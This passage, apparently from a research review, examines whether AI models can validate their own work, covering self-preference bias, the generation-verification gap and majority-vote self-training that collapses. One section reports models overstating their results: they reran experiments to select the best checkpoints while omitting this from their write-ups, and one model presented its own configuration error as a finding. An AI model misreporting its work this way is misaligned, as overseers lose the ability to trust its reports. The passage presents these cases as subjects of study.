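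Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability didn't reduce models' preference for their own outputs and could strengthen it.

In Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling*, the stated author of a piece of code had only a small effect on the grades models gave it. Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, graded 25 pieces of Python code with randomly assigned author labels. Claude gave about the same grades to code labelled as Claude's and as Codex's. Codex slightly favoured its own label over Claude's, and both gave somewhat higher grades to code labelled as a person's. This is consistent with the résumé study, because a model may respond to the style of its own writing while ignoring a label. It is harder to reconcile with the earlier finding that models were far more confident in wrong answers presented as their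 own than in the same answers presented as the user's, though that comparison may also have changed the answer's place in the conversation.

How much self-preference harms self-validation depends on the decision. Suppose a model scores its own answers one point too high on a ten-point scale. When it chooses among eight of its own attempts, the ranking doesn't change. But if it releases any answer that scores at least 7, it will now release answers that deserve 6. It will also choose its own answer worth 6 over a colleague's worth 6.5. A preference for familiar answers is worse because it affects even the choice among the model's own attempts, favouring the most typical one over an unusual but correct one.

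### Mistakes that models share

Using a different model to judge the answer removes the bias towards one's own work, but the second model may accept the same false claim, as Iyengar's eight judges often did. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) proposes shared errors as an explanation for the poor results on self-correction. If the generator and the checker fail in the same places, each round of criticism can make the system more confident without giving it any new information. The paper recommends generating varied proposals, judging them in a fresh context, and using something outside the model to select among them.

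A fresh context should help with the bias that arises when a model has just committed to an answer, but it can't remove a misconception that the model has in every conversation. The models in the earlier study of medical images had a fresh context and were still more lenient towards their own wrong answers.

*One axis no brake* reports that when most of the language models in a group start with the wrong answer, debate turns their shared mistake into a confident consensus. The models that started with the right answer have the same problem as a single model deciding whether to revise its answer, because to keep their answer they have to judge correctly that it is right.

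Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) observed in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that earlier research had focused on models checking their own answers and had rarely examined how they judge answers from other models, in the same family or in others. Without that comparison, a poor result could mean that a model has particular trouble judging its own answers or that it judges all answers badly.

### Work without an answer key

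The argument for self-validation is mostly about work that has no answer key, unlike the competition problems that are convenient for researchers. People have to grade work without an answer key, so the experiments are small and expensive, and few of them separate a model's judgement of its own work from its general ability.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a new way of training language models. Epoch compared their methods with a recently published method by human researchers that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

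Both models nevertheless overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best, which makes a useless method look good. If random variation between runs has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the true mean. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length without making clear that these mechanisms had little effect or came from existing work.

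The transcripts show that both models recognised that rerunning would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. At least on this point, the models caught the problem, but the write-up didn't reflect it. Owen and Bye leave open whether the cause was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The answer matters a great deal for whether models can judge their own work. In any of these cases, though, a person must check everything before relying on the write-up.

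Newer models had a different problem. Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human paper in training and tried to implement its method, but gave up after several disappointing experiments. The method was known to work, so Fable 5.1 had drawn the wrong conclusion from its own tests. The results must have been misleading, perhaps because its implementation was faulty.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) also describes how models did on tasks from the work of Epoch's own staff. Graders used the standards that Epoch applies to employees, and the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of them on average. That average measures general ability, but one incident shows a failure of self-validation much more clearly. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' responses too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented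 the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. It could have looked at a few of the failed runs, which would probably have revealed the mistake.

A later round included GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. This preference is more relevant to self-validation than the overall scores, since a model that rates its draft above a good example has no reason to improve it. But the models could be poor judges of quality in general, rather than biased towards their own work. To test this, one could ask each model to compare the same human work with another model's output. A model that judges quality poorly would prefer the other model's output too.

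Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do research from beginning to end. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), they gave agents the central questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' original researchers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Kirgis and colleagues identified several causes, including poor judgement of what is good enough to publish and failure to abandon unpromising approaches. Those two are failures of self-validation, unlike causes such as unimaginative responses to flaws in the research design, since an agent may know that its design is flawed and have no better idea.

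The graders had spent months on the same questions and may have favoured their own approach, and two papers are a very small sample. The study's own account, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, calls the evidence early and contrasts these results with the progress agents have made on research tasks whose success is easy to verify. That contrast would be expected if agents depend heavily on outside tests, but it doesn't prove that they do, because open-ended questions are also harder to answer. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving agents an expert's verdict on each draft, without suggestions. If their final papers became much better, poor judgement had been holding them back.

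## Training a system on its own judgements

A system that can tell its better answers from its worse ones could in principle train itself by producing many answers, scoring them, training on the ones it scored highest and repeating the process. Quintin Pope thinks autonomous learning in any field depends on this ability. In a passage that Byrnes quotes in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Pope calls this requirement a gap between generator and discriminator, meaning the system must be better at telling its good outputs from bad ones than at producing good ones.

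### The generation-verification gap

Judging and producing are different tasks, so it isn't obvious how to tell which of them a system does better. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, avoid the comparison by measuring how much the system's judgement improves its output. They define the *generation-verification gap* as

gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g) − J(f)

Here f is the generator, g is the checker and J is the average score, such as the share of correct answers. "Reweighted by g" means giving more weight to the answers the checker prefers, or discarding the others. In self-validation, f and g are the same model.

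On this definition, Pope's condition is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose a model's answers are right 90% of the time, and it accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its verdicts are right only 78% of the time, so it judges less accurately than it answers. But out of 100 answers it accepts 72 right ones and 4 wrong ones, so about 95% of the accepted answers are right, up from 90% before filtering. The gap is positive whenever the checker is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. For training to help, the answers must also vary in quality, and the updated model must reproduce the quality of the filtered answers.

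Song and colleagues measured the gap in open models of several sizes by sampling 128 answers to each question and having the model judge them. The smallest models had almost no gap in mathematics, although they could solve some of the problems. The largest of the four Qwen-2 models answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, but none of the four gained even one percentage point from judging its own answers, presumably because a model that never learned a fact can't recognise it either.

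Checking a Sudoku grid is much easier than filling it in, but the check helps only a model that can carry it out. On small 4×4 puzzles, only the largest models gained from filtering. Qwen-2 72B solved about 9% of the puzzles unaided and about 26% after filtering, while the three smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing.

The gap also fell almost to zero within two or three rounds when Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on their own filtered answers to school mathematics problems. It fell at a similar rate for models of different sizes. The models became more likely to be right on a single attempt but less likely to find the right answer at least once in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models fail to recognise right answers they rarely give, so training removes those answers.

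### Rewarding the majority answer

A model can also train on its own judgement without examining any answer, by treating agreement as a sign of correctness. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, use this procedure:

1. Take 16 questions without their answers.
2. Sample 32 solutions to each question from the model.
3. Treat the most common final answer to each question as the right one.
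4. Give each solution a reward of 1 if it reaches that answer and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Adjust the model slightly towards the rewarded solutions, then repeat with more questions.

Other methods use the model's confidence as the reward. For example, they may reward a solution according to the probability the model assigned to the words in it.

Consider a model with two questions. On the first, 40% of its samples give the right answer, and no other answer is as common. On the second, 30% give the right answer but 45% give the same wrong one. Suppose enough samples are drawn that the leading answer always wins the vote, and that each round of training doubles its odds. If the leading answer has share p, its new share is then

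2p / (2p + 1 − p)

and the other answers shrink in proportion.

| Round | First question: right | Second question: right | Second question: leading error | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% | 45% | 35% |
| 1 | 57% | 21% | 62% | 39% |
| 2 | 73% | 13% | 77% | 43% |
| 3 | 84% | 7% | 87% | 46% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Accuracy rises from 35% to 50% and then stops improving, with the model giving the same wrong answer to the second question every time. A majority vote over the model's samples would have reached 50% before training. Training only teaches the model to give the majority answer in one attempt. If the majority vote is used as the checker, the generation-verification gap falls from 15 points at the start to zero at the end, when all samples agree.

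Whether sharpening helps depends on how often the right answer is the model's most likely one. With a third question like the second, sharpening would leave average accuracy at 33%. With a fourth such question, it would lower average accuracy from 32.5% to 25%.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that the leading answer's share approaches 100% if the same answer keeps winning the vote and each update increases its share. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result. With few samples, the second most likely answer sometimes wins the vote, so the early rounds can change the outcome. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) treats this as a race between the leading answers and predicts before training for which questions the outcome is still undecided.

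### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems from outside those sets. Its accuracy peaked at about twice its level before training. On two of the sets, majority voting did about as well as training with the true answers. On the third, a set of about 17,400 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while it kept improving when the model was trained with the true answers.

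In the two-question example, accuracy only levels off, because each question's answers change independently. A real model uses the same parameters for every question, so it can also earn a perfect reward by giving one answer to everything. Shafayat and colleagues found that after the collapse, their model did almost exactly this, writing essentially random text followed by a stock answer that had little to do with the question.

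*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains why this collapse happens only when training uses many problems. An update that favours an answer to one problem also nudges the model's answers to others. With enough problems, these nudges reinforce each other faster than tendencies towards different answers on different problems can cancel them. In Ding's mathematical model, the number of problems needed for collapse is roughly proportional to the inverse square of how strongly they are coupled, so halving the coupling would allow about four times as many problems before collapse. In a small neural network, removing the shared direction of change prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

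He et al. compared five rewards based on agreement or confidence, using a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. All five raised accuracy at first and lowered it later. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution led to very short solutions, because each extra word lowers that probability. Two rewards for low uncertainty led to repetitive text, because repeated words are easy to predict. Majority voting was among the slowest to decline, but even with the most stable settings the model collapsed after about 1,000 training steps. The model did not collapse within 600 steps when trained on sets of 32 or 128 problems, but it did with sets of 512 or more.

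The early gains are weaker evidence of good judgement than they appear. He and colleagues also trained the model on 32 problems chosen so that its majority answer was nearly always wrong. It came to give those wrong answers more consistently, yet its scores on two competition tests went up. The training may have made it favour its leading answer more strongly in general, which would help on problems where that answer was right. Song and colleagues found that learning to present answers in the expected format can also raise scores. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites work in which models improved even with spurious rewards, and describes the question of when label-free training works as unsettled.

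When He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

A system could probably notice a complete collapse by itself. In Shafayat and colleagues' runs, the reward jumped and the model moved abruptly away from its original behaviour just as accuracy fell, and a system can detect both of those signs without labels. But no such sign would reveal the error on the second question in the example, because that question looks the same to the system as the first. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training.

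He and colleagues propose using the time to collapse as a label-free measure of how much a model would gain from training with true answers. It predicted those gains well across seven models. But they define collapse as the point where "reward accuracy", which compares the model's reward with the true one, falls below 1%, so the measure still needs labels.

### Self-training compared with true answers

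In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) measured how closely a model could match the results of training with true answers when it had only a list of questions and itself. In their puzzles, the solver works out from people's statements which of them are truthful knights and which are lying knaves. Puzzles with more people are harder.

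The model judged each of its solutions several times. If a large enough share of the verdicts agreed, the solution became an example of good or bad work, and otherwise it was discarded. Training then made the model favour the good examples over the bad. These are the results for Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters:

| Training | All puzzles | Puzzles with 6–8 people |
|---|---|---|
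| None | 31.0% | 10.3% |
| One round, own verdicts | 40.7% | 17.5% |
| One round, own verdicts and revisions | 42.2% | 17.1% |
| Three rounds, own verdicts | 44.1% | 19.7% |
| Easy puzzles then harder ones, own verdicts | 44.8% | 20.6% |
| One round, true answers | 46.6% | 21.4% |
| Easy puzzles with own verdicts, then harder ones with true answers | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Easy puzzles then harder ones, true answers | 53.3% | 28.2% |

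Training the model on its own verdicts improved its performance, but the best result without true answers was still 8.5 points below the best result with them. Its verdicts were an adequate substitute on the easy puzzles, since using true answers only for the harder puzzles worked as well as using them throughout. A model that learned the easy puzzles from true answers and the harder ones from its own verdicts did much worse, reaching 48.0% at most.

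Even the label-free figures depended slightly on labels. Qi and colleagues tried four thresholds for how strongly the verdicts had to agree, and the table gives the best results. Across these thresholds, accuracy for the label-free sequence from easy to harder puzzles ranged from 40.1% to 44.8%. Without labelled puzzles, the system would have had no sure way to choose the best threshold.

Larger models gained more. A 1-billion-parameter model barely improved, while a 12-billion-parameter model that revised its solutions rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached with true answers. This comparison probably favours self-training, because the model seems to have revised its solutions only in the label-free version. Qi and colleagues also found that self-training could raise the success rate on a single attempt while hardly changing the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts.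 This fits the sharpening example, in which training makes the model more likely to give answers it could already produce.

A simpler simulation isolates what outside evidence adds. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) had small search programs, not language models, guess the hidden rule behind a sequence of zeros and ones. They used 48 rules. Each program started with eight digits and added one more in each of 14 cycles. One program added its own prediction, another received the true digit at a random position, and a third requested the true digit at the position where its leading candidate rules disagreed most.

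| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on later digits | Rules recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's own prediction | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| True digit at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| True digit where candidate rules disagreed | 100% | 100% |

All three learners were perfectly consistent with the evidence they had accepted, so consistency couldn't distinguish the one that had learned nothing. The design largely guaranteed this result, because a rule can't conflict with a digit that it predicted itself, so the first learner had no reason to change its rule. Many rules also fit the same eight digits, and thought alone can't determine which one produced the sequence. The simulation is therefore a good model of questions about unknown facts, but a poor model of mathematics, where the axioms already determine the answer. Judgement did help learners choose useful questions. Those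 that chose their own took an average of about five cycles to find the rule, compared with about seven for those given random digits.

Outside evidence can become a very small part of training and still be enough. Zenil and colleagues consider a model that at each step mixes its own output with data from the world. If the world's share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the remaining error is the product

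1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …

which is 1/100 after 99 steps and continues towards zero. If the share falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half the original error remains forever. This calculation leaves out sampling noise and assumes that the outside data are correct. Still, it suggests that the total amount of correction matters more than the share at any one time.

### Training the checker itself

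Developers can instead train a model to judge better, but they usually need labels. Chen and colleagues had models solve mathematics problems and checked each result against a reference answer. They rewarded the models only for correctly judging whether their own solutions were right. Each batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model couldn't succeed by approving every solution.

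The skill carried over to solutions by another model. Before training, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, judged 46% of those solutions correctly. Training it to judge solutions raised this to 62%, while training it to solve problems left it at 46%. The 7-billion-parameter model showed a much smaller difference, rising from 64% to 70% when trained to judge and to 69% when trained to solve. The claim that learning to solve problems doesn't improve judgement may therefore apply mainly to small models.

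Training in judgement also improved problem-solving. On six mathematics tests, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4% after learning only to judge and 38.9% after learning only to solve, and the version trained to judge used about a quarter as much text. But training used labels to shape every verdict, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether the benefits extend beyond mathematics.

DeepSeekMath-V2 depends less on human labels as training goes on. After training the checker on the mathematicians' scores, Shao and colleagues used many automated checks to label harder proofs, then trained the checker on those labels without further human annotation. This extended the mathematicians' standards to proofs they hadn't graded. But the later labels still came from a checker trained on their grades, and all the work was in mathematics, where a proof contains nearly everything needed to judge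 it.

*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) describes the method with the least outside supervision. It tries to teach a model which tasks it can do. Starting from a small set of verified examples, the model invents tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible. It then judges each task eight times and, as in other majority-vote training, the reward is the share of verdicts that agree with the majority.

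After 30 rounds of training, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, agreed with its own earlier classifications 43.0% of the time, up from 33.6%. Kale and Dhami describe this as a 28% gain, which is the relative increase. The model may have become more consistent without judging any better. Stronger evidence is that the skill carried over to SelfAware, a set of labelled answerable and unanswerable questions that weren't part of the training loop. Llama's F1 score on SelfAware, which combines precision and recall, rose from 56.1% to 63.1%, and Qwen 2.5 7B's rose from 62.2% to 68.3%.

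People still had to correct the process. During spot checks, Kale and Dhami noticed that the models were inventing very simple or very complicated tasks because these made agreement easy. They added filters to remove near-duplicates, garbled tasks and tasks containing giveaway words such as "video". Progress had levelled off by the last few rounds, and the researchers didn't have the computing power to continue.

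### Judgement without an outside anchor

Byrnes objected to Pope that human judgement improves without ground truth. If a model's judgement did the same, a new gap could open each time training closed the old one. The gap disappeared in Song and colleagues' experiments, which is evidence against this for the models they tested. KnowRL is some evidence that a model's judgement can improve this way, but only for recognising unanswerable questions, and it relied on verified examples and hand-written filters.

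Qi and colleagues found a more direct sign of improvement in Gemma 3 4B, which judged solutions to the training puzzles more accurately after one round of training on its own verdicts. He and colleagues found a similar result in Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. A model that rewarded itself according to its own verdicts first became worse at judging, apparently because it was learning to exploit its own errors of judgement. Its judgement then recovered while its solutions kept improving, and it didn't collapse during the experiment. The model did the arithmetic itself, so this was an internal check on a question that needs no further facts, although He and colleagues class the reward as external because arithmetic determines the answer.

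Both results may partly reflect better solutions rather than better judgement. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. If the generator improves from 62% to 71% accuracy, as Gemma roughly did on puzzles with two or three people, the share of correct verdicts rises from 71% to about 75% even though the checker hasn't changed. To rule this out, researchers could have the model judge the same set of solutions before and after training.

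The models in these experiments had already learned from human writing, so the experiments can test only whether judgement keeps improving once new outside evidence stops arriving. So far the clearest gains last a few rounds or come from puzzles and arithmetic, where the question contains everything needed to check an answer. The models were also small by current standards. Self-training helped Qi and colleagues' larger models more than their smallest, so the leading models may do better, but these experiments can't show whether their judgement would keep improving or level off after a few rounds.
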